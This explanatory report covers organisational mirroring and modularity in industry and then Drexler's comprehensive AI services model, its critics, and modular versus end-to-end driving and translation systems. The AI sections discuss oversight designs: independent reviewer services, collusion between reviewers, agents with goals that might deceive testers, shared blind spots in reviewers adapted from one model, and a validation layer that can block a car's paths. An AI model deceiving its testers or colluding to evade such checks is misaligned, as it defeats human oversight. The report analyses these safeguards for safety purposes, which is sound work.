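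The study doesn't show that the organisations caused the difference. Volunteers may prefer to join projects whose code is already modular, because they can contribute without understanding all of it. Open-source projects also tend to start late, when their developers can learn from older products. MacCormack and colleagues answer the point about timing by pointing to Linux and Solaris, which date from about the same time and both draw on the older system Unix.

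These results are compatible with the poor match that Colfer and Baldwin found inside open projects. (Baldwin worked on both papers.) A scattered community may produce a program that is modular overall even if its most active members work on whichever modules they like.

MacCormack and colleagues also mention that the managers they worked with at commercial firms almost always believed their designs were highly modular. The direct links in a program are easy to list, but the chains of indirect links, which account for much of the propagation cost, are hard to see. An experienced team can evidently misjudge how the parts of its own product affect each other, even in software, where every link is on record.

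### When is a close match a handicap?

The other 74 studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review looked at performance, and 70 of them concerned firms or industries. (The paper gives 64, but its individual counts add up to 70, which is also what remains of the 74 after subtracting four studies of open projects.)

| | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisation matched the product** | 21 | 6 |
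| **Knowledge extended beyond the firm's tasks** | 20 | 0 |
| **No match** | 13 | 10 |

The second row shows a perfect record, but it may be missing failures. Colfer and Baldwin point out that management scholars like to study successful firms, and that firms may have tried partial mirroring and failed without anyone writing about them. The same bias affects the whole table, in which successes outnumber failures by more than three to one.

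In five of the six cases where a matched organisation did poorly, the firms either faced an architectural innovation from outside or could not carry one out. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap. One of the five is Henderson and Clark's aligner study, so four are additional evidence. Two of these four describe chemical, steel and pharmaceutical companies whose established habits kept them from noticing innovations that cut across their departments. In another, engineers relied on working relationships from an earlier aircraft design, and the resulting flaws grounded two fleets. So aligner makers were not unique, though four cases can't show how often matched firms fall into the trap.

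The remaining case is the building industry in the United States, where separate specialist firms divide the work in a way that suits current building methods. The industry has been unable to adopt innovations that require several specialists to change together. Like the two fan makers, the specialists may have noticed a better method but failed to agree on who would pay for the change.

Specialists lost more clearly in the bicycle industry. Bicycle makers could once combine drive-train parts, such as gears and chains, from different suppliers. Shimano then introduced a set of parts designed to work together. It performed better, demand for the separate parts disappeared, and the specialist firms left the market. Colfer and Baldwin take the case from research by Sebastian Fixson and Jin-Kyu Park, and do not say whether the specialists overlooked an integrated design or saw its merits but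 could not build one.

A new architecture can also be more modular than the old one, as it was in all seven industries in the first table. In those industries, specialists entered with modules that eventually replaced the products of vertically integrated firms. IBM's System/360, the first modular computer system, started this process in computing. So an integrated firm can miss a modular redesign, just as specialists can miss an integrated one. Colfer and Baldwin cite some evidence that integrated firms handle architectural innovation better than specialised firms, but they warn that a new modular architecture can still take an integrated firm by surprise.

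### Stable parts and demanding customers

Whether a firm can safely let its suppliers work alone may depend on how stable the design of the parts is. Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2012), in *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis*, examined 100 components and their supply relationships at three air conditioner makers. When a component's architecture was stable, the makers exchanged less information with its supplier if the component was loosely coupled to the rest of the product. The mirroring hypothesis predicts this, because the two firms have less to discuss when the interface is already settled.

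But modularity alone did not make a firm's relationship with its supplier work better. Relationships worked better when the firms shared more information, though the benefit was smaller for modular components. A standard interface therefore replaces some information sharing, and its usefulness depends on the interface staying right. The study covers only three firms in one industry, so it is better evidence about components than about which kinds of firm do well.

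Some customers want a product whose parts work together unusually well, even when the interfaces are standard. Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, studied 173 firms that build computers on Intel's x86 architecture. These firms could buy standard versions of almost every part, and mirroring would predict that they all did. Firms whose customers demanded high performance or reliability were more likely to use non-standard parts.

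Leo attributes this to fine-tuning, in which a firm adjusts the settings of several standard parts together. For a busy website, it might adjust the networking module and the database so that the computer handles more data. The firm doesn't redesign either part, but it needs to understand how both work inside. The explanation is plausible, but the data only partly test it, because Leo measured whether firms avoided standard components, and a firm can fine-tune a computer made entirely of them.

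### The modularity trap

Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki described a related danger in 2001, which they called the modularity trap. While the interfaces between parts are stable, a firm can organise itself around modules and buy many of them from specialists. If a new technology then makes the parts depend on each other again, the firm no longer has the knowledge to design them together.

Their example was the head of a disc drive, the part that reads data from the spinning disc. Each bit of data is a small magnetised area. As engineers made the bits smaller to fit more on a disc, the signal became weaker and the head had to sit closer to the surface. According to *Magnetoresistive heads*, a technical history, the solution was a more sensitive head and a new kind of disc coated in a thin film. The new head detected a magnetic field through a change in electrical resistance.

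The design of the head now depended closely on the disc and on the gap between them. A drive maker that had bought its heads to a fixed specification would have had little reason to study that dependence. IBM, which had much of the knowledge in-house, was first to market with the new heads in 1990. Computer History Museum's *Oral History Panel on Advanced Thin Film Disk Heads* (2006) credits IBM with most of the key work on the thin-film heads that led up to them.

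The case fits the idea of a trap, but the change was also partly radical, so IBM's research budget may have mattered more than its knowledge of how heads and discs interact. A head that senses resistance works on a different principle from the older kind, in which the moving disc induced a current in a coil. Hewlett-Packard also developed such heads independently, so IBM was not the only large firm that could do it.

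*Towards a dynamics of modularity* (2005), a later study of the same industry, adds that a firm in this position struggles to adapt, and that its past choices can make the trap worse. For instance, a firm that has bought its heads for ten years probably employs few people who could judge whether to start making them.

Firms can also adopt modules before they know how the parts interact. Colfer and Baldwin found ten studies in which this hurt performance. Chrysler gave a supplier detailed interface specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers and left the supplier to design the wipers. The supplier misunderstood some specifications, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and telephoned each other daily, and the design worked.

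Ford tried a similar division on a larger scale in the 1990s and early 2000s, when it handed the design and testing of whole sections of its cars to suppliers. It moved quickly and failed. Hyundai moved more slowly, working out dependencies as it found them, and seemed to be succeeding when Colfer and Baldwin wrote. They take the comparison from MacDuffie.

### Firms that know more than they make

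Aircraft-engine makers buy many of their components but still have to make sure the whole engine works. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied how engine makers did this for engine control systems. They found that such firms need to know about more technologies than they use in their own production. A firm that buys components from others but designs and is responsible for the whole product is called a systems integrator.

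Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt give two reasons for the extra knowledge. The technologies in an engine develop at different speeds, so an advance in one can upset its balance with the rest. If a supplier's electronics improve quickly, for example, somebody has to work out whether the fuel system can use them. The parts also affect each other in ways nobody can predict from the interface rules. An engine maker that knew only about its own parts could not tell which supplier should solve the resulting problems.

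*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* argues that deciding whether to make or buy a product is separate from deciding whether to keep the knowledge behind it. An engine maker can stop building control systems but still employ people who understand them. Those people are expensive, and they may seem unnecessary while nothing is changing.

The arrangement addresses the weakness that Henderson and Clark found at GCA, where few engineers were responsible for the links between components. It is less clear whether it prevents such failures, because the two grounded fleets in Colfer and Baldwin's review also come from the aircraft industry. Extensive knowledge therefore does not guarantee that engineers will question a long-standing link between components.

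### ASML and Nikon

Nikon and Canon together held about 70 to 75% of the world stepper market until about 1995. The Dutch company ASML had less than 10% in 1990. *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003) reports that ASML's share reached 14% in 1995 and 30% in 2000. In the first half of 2002 ASML led with 45%, ahead of Nikon with 31% and Canon with 20%. Part of the increase came from buying the American maker SVGL; the two companies' combined share in 2000 was 37%. ASML opened in 1984 with 47 employees, according to a recent book from LannooCampus, and has since become Europe's largest technology company.

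ASML made much less of its machines than its rivals did. The German optical company Carl Zeiss supplied all its projection lenses, and the electronics group Philips supplied the stages that move the wafer and the mask. Nikon and Canon developed and built their own lenses and stages. ASML's case counts against the idea that making the parts helps a firm understand the whole machine. It is also an exception to Adner and Kapoor's finding that aligner makers with their own lenses had larger market shares.

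Chuma and Aoshima, who interviewed staff at all three companies, disagree with the many people in the industry who credited ASML's success to outsourcing and to a modular machine that made outsourcing possible. The three firms bought their light sources from the same kinds of outside specialist, so the light source gave none of them an advantage. Philips's stages had a good reputation, but the chip makers interviewed for the study saw no obvious difference between them and the Japanese ones.

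Industry experts told Chuma and Aoshima that Nikon and Canon had better lenses until the mid-1990s. The advantage then almost disappeared, because new instruments let lens makers measure small distortions precisely and trace them to their causes. Chuma and Aoshima think this probably strengthened ASML. If so, ASML caught up partly because of a change in how firms made one component, the lens.

ASML was also more closely tied to its suppliers than the word "outsourcing" suggests. Philips had co-founded the company and did not float it on the stock market until 1995. Many of ASML's employees had worked at Philips, which had its headquarters in a city 20 minutes away by car. The two firms worked together on stages from the early phases of each new product, and research and development made up 34% of what ASML bought from Philips in 1999. ASML and Zeiss exchanged scientists and engineers, and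 a former head of Zeiss sat on ASML's supervisory board.

Hiroyuki Chuma extends the argument in a second paper, *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* (2005). He argues that lithography machines had become too complicated for a few people with broad knowledge to integrate. An ASML machine from 2000 had more than six times as many processors as one from 1989, and about eight times as many sensors and motors. Many people had thought Japanese manufacturers were especially good at integral products like these, which engineers have to tune as a whole after assembly.

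Nikon's first stepper depended on such a person, Shoichiro Yoshida. If Chuma is right, the arrangement that helped Nikon beat GCA in the 1980s became inadequate as the machine grew more complex.

Chuma thinks ASML coped better through what he calls interim modularity. Its engineers divided the machine into modules during development, knowing the division was imperfect. (Researchers who analysed the more than ten million lines of control software in ASML's machines guessed that 20 to 30% of it cut across modules.) The division still helped people communicate while they worked by trial and error. When a test wafer came out badly, for example, they would have had a shared description of the machine and some idea of which specialists to ask.

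This seems to conflict with the first paper, which denied that modular architecture was a major source of ASML's success. Both claims can be true if modularity mattered because it helped specialists communicate, not because it let them avoid communicating. Chuma's evidence comes partly from ASML's collaboration on papers for SPIE, an optics society, and partly from how it developed its software. Joint papers are a reasonable sign that specialists in different firms worked together, but they aren't evidence of who understood the machine as a whole.

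Nikon had not fallen far behind technically, either. Chuma lists machines from both companies that could print details of 0.065 microns in 2004, and Nikon's could process 140 wafers an hour, compared with 122 for ASML's. He thinks Nikon still had better technology for individual parts of the machine. In the same year, ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay Nikon $147 million in licence fees to settle a dispute over its patents. Like RCA in the days of the transistor radio, Nikon owned technology that its more successful rival had to license.

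Some Japanese specialists gave a simpler explanation. Japan's chip makers, which had been Nikon's largest customers, were losing ground to foreign competitors. Trade had helped Nikon against GCA in the 1980s and may have hurt it in the 1990s. Chuma and Aoshima accept that demand matters but find deeper causes in how the Japanese firms organised their research.

ASML's rise doesn't refute Henderson and Clark. They claimed that established firms misread changes in the links between parts, and nobody has documented an incident in which Nikon examined an ASML machine and took it for a copy of its own. The case does count against the idea that a firm must make the main components to understand how they fit together. However, Chuma and Aoshima suspect that much of ASML's know-how in alignment came from Zeiss and Philips, though they admit they lack the evidence to prove it. The three firms may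 have held this understanding between them and kept it useful by working closely together.

### Teams, project managers and partners

A firm can also try to change who works with whom. Henderson and Clark thought cross-department teams might help, and Colfer and Baldwin describe several that did. Black & Decker brought together people from many departments to redesign its power tools around a common set of parts, which let it produce a wide range of tools. Sony designed the Walkman in a similar way. A team at Netscape reorganised the code of the Mozilla web browser after outside volunteers rejected it as too complex.

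Conway described a tendency for close colleagues inside one firm to produce a tightly connected design, but these teams produced modular ones. In each case managers had already recognised the better architecture and made it a priority. The examples therefore support using teams to build a new architecture, though all of them are successes, and they give little evidence of whether a team would have noticed the need for one.

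The evidence for strong project managers has a similar limit. In *Product Development Performance* (1991), Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto compared car makers and found that firms tended to develop cars faster and with less engineering work when a "heavyweight" manager was responsible for the concept of the whole car and had real influence over engineers in every department. This manager's job includes the links between parts, and GCA largely lacked anyone in that role. But the cars in the study all had much the same basic architecture, and a manager who has built many successful cars may be as attached to that architecture as anyone else.

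When several companies each hold part of the knowledge, a long-term partnership can replace a common employer. Colfer and Baldwin found 13 studies in which firms successfully shared closely connected design work through relational contracts, which depend on trust and expected future business as well as enforceable terms. Toyota, Honda and Nissan taught their suppliers their own production methods and set clear rules for dividing the savings. Apple committed to buying parts from the manufacturer SCI for three years, and the two firms agreed to assess each other's innovations together.

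Partnership does not always work. Polaroid wanted its suppliers to help design the film and batteries for its SX-70 camera, but they were unresponsive, and it eventually made both itself. In every successful collaboration that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed, the partners had compatible motives. They wanted either a product that none could build alone, or a better component and a smoother relationship. A supplier whose part would disappear from the new design has no such reason to help, though it may know more than any other firm about how that part affects the others.

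## What does the AI-services model assume about dividing up the work?

A car maker has to decide which engineers will design which parts. Similarly, AI developers have to decide whether to build a separate system for each task or train one system to do many. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even extremely capable AI will mostly consist of separate systems working together, a model he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

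LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler was responding to earlier work on AI safety, which commonly envisioned a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rewrites its own design, acquires every skill and pursues open-ended goals. He thinks developers could get the same abilities from a collection of services, with less danger and no loss of efficiency.

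### General ability from many services

Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation service receives a text, returns it in another language and then stops. Translating well may require a great deal of knowledge about chemistry, history and human motives, possibly more than any person has, but the service uses that knowledge only to translate the text. So "bounded" describes the task rather than the knowledge, and a service can be a very large system.

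Any fixed set of services would leave some tasks undone. Drexler's collection is comprehensive because it includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants to automate a task that no existing system performs. One service would interpret the request, others would suggest and test designs, and another would monitor the finished system.

The collection also needs a way to match tasks to services. Drexler suggests giving each task and each service a list of numbers, chosen so that a task's list is similar to the lists of services that do it well. To compare two lists, a computer can scale each to length 1, multiply the matching entries and add the results. For a task with the list (0.8, 0.6), a service with the list (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a service with (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, so the task goes to the second. Real lists would have tens to thousands of entries. If no service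 is close enough, the task goes to a slower service that builds a new service for it. This method works for a task that somebody can already describe, but it would not show that two existing tasks should be combined.

Drexler separates the development of a service from its use. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to contain the tools for building one. Developers can also pool experience from many copies of a system. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 hours of driving. A car that drives 500 hours a year would meet it about once in 200 years, but a fleet of 10,000 such cars would meet it about 50 times a year. The developer can learn from all these cases and test new software before sending it to every car. The model therefore allows a developer to redesign several services at once but doesn't require it.

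### Why the parts would stay separate

Drexler expected separate parts mainly because tasks differ so much. In his example, a developer training a single system end to end (all at once, on its final results) for conversation, driving and AI research would have to find inputs, an internal design and a measure of success that suited all three. Researchers had found it hard to transfer learning even between similar games, so he saw no compelling advantage in training one system on radically different tasks.

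A component that learns one skill thoroughly can also serve many products. Children rarely chase balls across roads, so a system that learned about people only from driving might not expect it. A separate model of human behaviour could learn from playgrounds, where children often chase balls, and help the car. Drexler calls such reuse a powerful form of transfer learning, the use of knowledge from one task in another. He thinks a shared component transfers knowledge better than one giant training run.

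He supports this with a comparison to human organisations. Chemists, financial managers and mechanical engineers can train at the same time because their subjects have little to do with each other. A chemical company needs all of them, but the people who coordinate their work need only part of what each one knows. Dividing the work was an advantage in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations, where the products had a similar structure.

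Real tasks may lack this structure even when the subjects involved are separate. Optics and mechanics are different disciplines, but they were closely linked in GCA's steppers.

Drexler also cites a Google translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. The networks started with the same design but came to specialise in different features of language during training. This shows that dividing up the work can be efficient. But the developers trained the networks together on translation and did not assign the specialities, so the example is better evidence for parts inside an end-to-end system than for separately built services.

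According to Drexler, developers won't need to divide a broad ability into services, because they start with parts and combine them. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would combine systems for vision, planning and speech recognition. This avoids Marengo and Dosi's problem of finding the ideal division. It also means that the division will depend on which parts developers already have.

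### Boundaries and safety

The inside of a large neural network is hard to understand, but people can control what information a service receives and examine what it passes on. Drexler argues that this has several safety benefits.

Developers can test a part separately. For example, one service might predict whether people would approve of a plan, so that other services can use its predictions. These are easier to interpret when they come from a separate service than from part of an agent with its own goals, which might have a reason to deceive the tester. Once a part has proved reliable, developers can reuse it in other systems.

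They can also compare competing versions of a service, ask other services to review a proposal, and set one service to find faults in another's work. These checks depend on the reviewers being independent. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a dangerous flaw 40% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If they all miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 40%. Drexler recommends giving reviewers different knowledge and roles and no memory of earlier cases, which would also make it harder for them to collude.

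He doesn't claim that CAIS is safe as a whole. Services could help people do harm or build dangerous agents, and a group of connected services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody intended.

The safety benefits also depend on a prediction about technology. Drexler accepts that end-to-end training might scale to systems with extremely broad abilities, at a reasonable cost and with good results. Developers might then be unable to identify a system's separate functions, let alone test them intensively. He expects otherwise because tasks are diverse and reuse is valuable.

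Drexler makes the prediction harder to test by allowing that components can be "distinct, yet deeply integrated" in their algorithms and internal representations. For instance, two services might exchange long lists of numbers instead of words, and developers might train them further as a pair. Each would still be a separate system with its own job, but they would be coupled, like the parts of Ulrich's integral trailer. Developers who tested one service alone would learn little about how it would behave with a different partner, and people could not easily read the messages between the two. A system could therefore fit the description of CAIS and still lack most of its safety benefits, which require simple, stable interfaces as well as separate parts.

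### The case for end-to-end systems

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised Drexler's report in January 2019 and disagreed with its forecast. Robin Hanson quotes the main passage in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Shah thought deep learning had shown that an end-to-end system works better than a structured one wherever developers can build it. He wrote that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics. He agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches need less computing power. But he expected a single AGI to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

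Two years later Shah restated his view more carefully. For any given task, he wrote, an end-to-end system will do better once it has enough data, model capacity and computing power, and a structured system will typically do better until then. Harder tasks need more of all three. Suppose an end-to-end system needs 1,000 units of computing power for an easy task and 100,000 for a hard one. If developers can use 100 units today and ten times as much every two years, end-to-end systems will do better on the easy task in two years and on the hard one in six. By then, developers will be using structured systems for even harder tasks.

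Shah limited this claim to cases like those in the system's training, and he granted that a structured system would handle unfamiliar cases better. For a self-driving car, a child chasing a ball may be an unfamiliar case. So he and Drexler could both be right about performance and still disagree about which system is better if they weigh rare failures differently.

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, described a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

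He used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of other knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another service that wrote the essay.

Ngo objected to requiring modules whose jobs and interfaces people can understand, because he thought people weren't clever enough to work out the best structure themselves. He did not deny that an AGI might contain modules. The specialised networks in Google's translator fit his view at least as well as Drexler's, since their division of labour was learned in training. Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, combining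 the services in one system that could learn new tasks quickly would probably be more efficient.

Ngo's point about coordination is the most relevant to architectural knowledge. Some service has to choose and combine the others for an unfamiliar job. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to manage complicated plans over long periods, making it much like the general agent that CAIS was meant to replace. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, so their real disagreement was about whether such a division could compete.

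If coordinators need only a limited part of what specialists know, as Drexler claims, that would help his case. But an overseer of AI services might need wide knowledge of the parts, as aircraft-engine makers do.

Human checking can also slow a project. Peter McCluskey, another reviewer whom Hanson quotes, considered a project to cure cancer. In Drexler's model, people would divide the project into narrower goals and verify that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought this could delay a cure by hours or perhaps months compared with an AGI. He had not found a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use the AGI, but he called this one "close enough to be unsettling".

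### Hanson's comparison with firms and software

Hanson, an economist, was more sympathetic to Drexler. He thought the critics expected work to come in very large "lumps", meaning sets of tasks that one system can do far more efficiently than several. He compared this to Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would dominate the economy.

Economists have since studied at length why firms make some things and buy others. A firm tends to do better making something itself if the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson added that novices typically overestimate how easy it is to build large software systems without much structure. He also wrote that particular kinds of systems have become more or less integrated over time, but that these changes are weak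 evidence of any general trend.

Earlier cases support him on the last point. Shimano made the bicycle drive train more integrated, while IBM's System/360 made computers more modular. But we can't infer from the lack of a general trend which way AI will go.

The comparison with firms is also weaker than the comparison with software, because ownership doesn't determine architecture. For example, one company could own a thousand separate services, and ten small companies could each sell a single end-to-end system.

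Drexler answered that modularity usually makes a system more general. End-to-end training suits a task with one final result, but a broad system produces many results, and each component can contribute to several of them. Drexler also argues that an AGI would need some way of combining its skills, that calling it a single agent only hides this mechanism, and that any mechanism that works inside an AGI should also work between services.

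This argument shows that services could match an AGI if developers knew which mechanism to copy. Ngo objected that developers probably wouldn't know, because training would have found a structure that nobody could have designed.

### After large language models

The report appeared a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Developers have since come to rely on foundation models, which they train once on a broad range of data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after the report, criticises the report for neglecting these models. The writer's general impression of CAIS was that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though Drexler may not have intended this.

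An invented example in the post shows why that would be wasteful. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion.

This weakens Drexler's argument from the diversity of tasks, because very different tasks can draw on the same expensive training. Specialised systems would still be useful, because general models cost more to run. A company that only needs translation will want a smaller model, while a system that does a chief executive's job might need to be as general as possible.

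However, few firms can afford to train a leading foundation model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* therefore predicts that most important systems will be adapted from a handful of originals. A fault in an original may reappear in all the systems adapted from it. Five reviewers adapted from the same model could share a blind spot, and the chance that all five miss a flaw would then be closer to 40% than to 1%.

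In 2023 Drexler looked back at his report and agreed that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that broad abilities in one system would add complexity. General agents also looked easier to build than he had thought.

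He still thought his abstract model fit well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. He expected the best general services to use several models, and he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents offered more value.

In this revised version, two services may be the same model in different roles. A company might give a model one set of instructions for drafting contracts and another for checking them. People can still read what the drafter passes to the checker, so part of the benefit of a visible boundary remains. The checker is less independent, though, because it learned from the same data as the drafter. It would also take a measured comparison with one model doing all the work to show that dividing the job produces better contracts, since a general model can fill both roles whether or not the division helps.

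Drexler continues to write about these ideas in the series *AI Prospects*. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by a longtime reader, he accepts that agents are possible but thinks AI could transform the world without them. He also thinks many safety properties could come more from the design of the whole system than from the trustworthiness of each part. The essay describes his recent work as an account of what people could build, more than a prediction or a prescription.

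One of the 2019 report's claims was a prediction that efficiency and quality would favour separate services. If end-to-end systems kept outperforming separate services, that would count against the prediction. It would not refute the more modest claim that people could choose to build services, but they would have to accept worse performance to do so.

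## Have integrated AI systems outperformed assemblies of separate parts?

Rohin Shah predicted that end-to-end systems would do better once developers had enough data and computing power. Engineers have built some products both as integrated systems and as pipelines of separate stages, and comparing the two can partly test his prediction. The results differ by field. Developers of self-driving cars have moved towards integrated systems, while pipelines were still winning speech-translation competitions in 2025. Teams of language-model agents do much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others.

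### What a pipeline loses between stages

In a speech-translation pipeline, a recogniser turns speech into text and a translator turns the text into another language. Suppose the sound alone suggests a 60% chance that the speaker said "desert" and a 40% chance of "dessert". The rest of the sentence is about a restaurant, and that context alone makes "dessert" nine times as likely as "desert". Combining the two kinds of evidence gives "dessert" a chance of (0.4 × 9) ÷ (0.4 × 9 + 0.6), or about 86%. But if the recogniser passes on only its first choice, the translator receives "desert", with no sign that the decision was close.

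Engineers could widen the interface so that the recogniser passes on both words with their probabilities. But they have to know what the translator needs, and they may overlook something, such as the speaker's tone of voice, which a transcript also leaves out.

Separate training causes another problem, because a stage can meet its own target while the final output is wrong. In a toy system, the first stage multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 3. An input of 1 gives 6, but the right answer is 9. If the first stage's target is 2, its developers find no error and leave it alone. Joint training works backwards from the final error. Raising the first multiplier by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 would raise it by 0.2, so the training procedure increases both, the first by more. This method, called backpropagation, adjusts up to billions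 of such numbers in a real network.

Backpropagation only works across an interface that can pass on small changes. A recogniser that outputs a single word prevents this, because its output can't change gradually from "desert" to "dessert". Stages that train together therefore usually exchange lists of numbers, which people can't easily read.

If developers score a self-driving car's perception stage on its average error, a one-metre mistake about a parked car 80 metres away counts as much as a one-metre mistake about a cyclist just ahead. Training the whole system on the quality of its driving would penalise the mistake about the cyclist far more, because it changes which path is safe.

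Long pipelines also accumulate failures. If each stage is 95% reliable and the stages fail independently, three stages all succeed 86% of the time (0.95³) and ten stages only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This does not prove that joint training does better, because an integrated system has to solve the same problems internally and could succeed more or less than 60% of the time. A later stage can also repair an earlier mistake, as when a translator guesses the right spelling of a name. Developers could also improve the separate stages instead, and if each were 99% reliable, all ten would succeed 90% of the time.

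### Self-driving cars

A conventional self-driving system has separate stages for perception (finding the road and the objects on it), prediction (estimating where other road users will go) and planning (choosing the car's path). UniAD, a research system from 2023, combined them in one network. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), UniAD kept a recognisable module for each task but connected the modules through learned queries, so its developers could train each one and also optimise them together for the final plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it treated perception and prediction only as means to a good plan.

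UniAD's developers had tested it only in open loop, meaning on recorded drives where the other cars don't respond to it. A planner can score well on recorded drives and still do badly in traffic that reacts to it.

*UniTeD* (2026) compared separate and unified versions of a more recent driving system, both using the same kind of planning module. The unified version scored 2.8 points higher on PDMS, a 100-point driving score that combines measures such as collision avoidance and progress. The paper credits joint learning with easing the bottleneck between the stages and reducing the build-up of errors, though this comparison can't separate the two effects. The result is good evidence that integration helped this system, but the gain is modest and the developers measured it on their own design.

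Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has largely integrated its driving AI but has refused to integrate it fully. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) for fast reactions, while a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers, and in training the error signal runs back through all of them. The model also produces structured descriptions of objects and roads, which other software can check.

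Drexler's phrase "distinct, yet deeply integrated" describes this design well. The parts have different jobs, but Waymo trains them together and they depend on each other.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the company replaced many specialized modules with a few large models. The industry used to build one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. These modules became impossible to maintain at scale, and the large models made better use of data and computing power. But Waymo considers it too risky to have one network turn camera images into steering commands. A separate validation layer in its cars checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

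Suppose the driving model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions, and the validation layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in a million decisions. But their failures may not be fully independent, because in Waymo's 2025 description, the same decoder that plans the path also produces signals for validating it. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, a check that relies on the model's list of objects could miss the pedestrian too. Waymo doesn't publish how often this happens.

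Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on fully end-to-end driving, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Outsiders can't inspect those internal tests, and strict safety standards would favour Waymo because it has a long head start in testing.

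Tesla's experience, by contrast, led it away from modular code. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said modular code had been much easier to debug but that writing human values into it was really difficult. Wayve argues that a single trained network adapts more easily to new cities.

Road-safety records can't settle this disagreement yet. Waymo had driven more than 270 million autonomous miles by the end of June 2026. In its 2025 account, it claimed over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that compares its cars with people rather than with another architecture. Even if Waymo's cars proved safer than Tesla's, the validation layer might not be the reason, since Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps where Tesla relies on cameras. Neither company, though,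 wants to return to a large collection of separately built modules.

### Speech translation

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) found that pipelines were the most reliable systems overall for speech translation, although the newest "SpeechLLMs", language models that take in speech without first transcribing it, matched or beat them in various settings. The study tested 12 pipelines, six SpeechLLMs and four older direct systems on 13 language pairs, including speech with background noise, strong accents and switches between languages.

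The table compares the best pipeline with the best SpeechLLM on each general test. The scores come from an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher is better.

| Test | Best pipeline | Best SpeechLLM |
|---|---|---|
| **FLEURS, from English** | 93.6 | 94.7 |
| **FLEURS, into English** | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| **CoVoST2, from English** | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| **CoVoST2, into English** | 85.4 | 85.2 |
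| **Europarl-ST, from English** | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| **Europarl-ST, into English** | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| **WMT, from English** | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The results are nearly even. Papi and colleagues note that human judges agree with the measure about 90% of the time when two systems differ by 2 points, and none of these differences is that large. The comparison also slightly favours pipelines, because the best of 12 systems tends to beat the best of six equally good ones.

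The case for pipelines rests more on consistency. When translating from English on FLEURS, all 12 pipelines scored between 91.7 and 93.6, while the SpeechLLMs ranged from 71.0 to 94.7. The speech model OWSM scored 51.7 when it translated directly, but 91.8 when it transcribed the speech and the language model Aya translated the transcript.

Pipelines weren't consistent on the WMT test, which uses YouTube clips, many with background noise. Those that began with the speech model Seamless scored about 36, whichever of three language models came next, while those that began with another recogniser, Whisper, scored about 65. The language models evidently couldn't restore what Seamless had lost.

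Someone who has to choose one system for everything might read these results differently. The SpeechLLM Qwen3-Omni scored higher than the pipeline of Whisper and Aya on all seven general tests, but lower on conversations that mix Mandarin and English (70.3 versus 78.8). Papi and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The strongest systems of both kinds were also the largest, so size probably explains part of the difference between good and bad SpeechLLMs.

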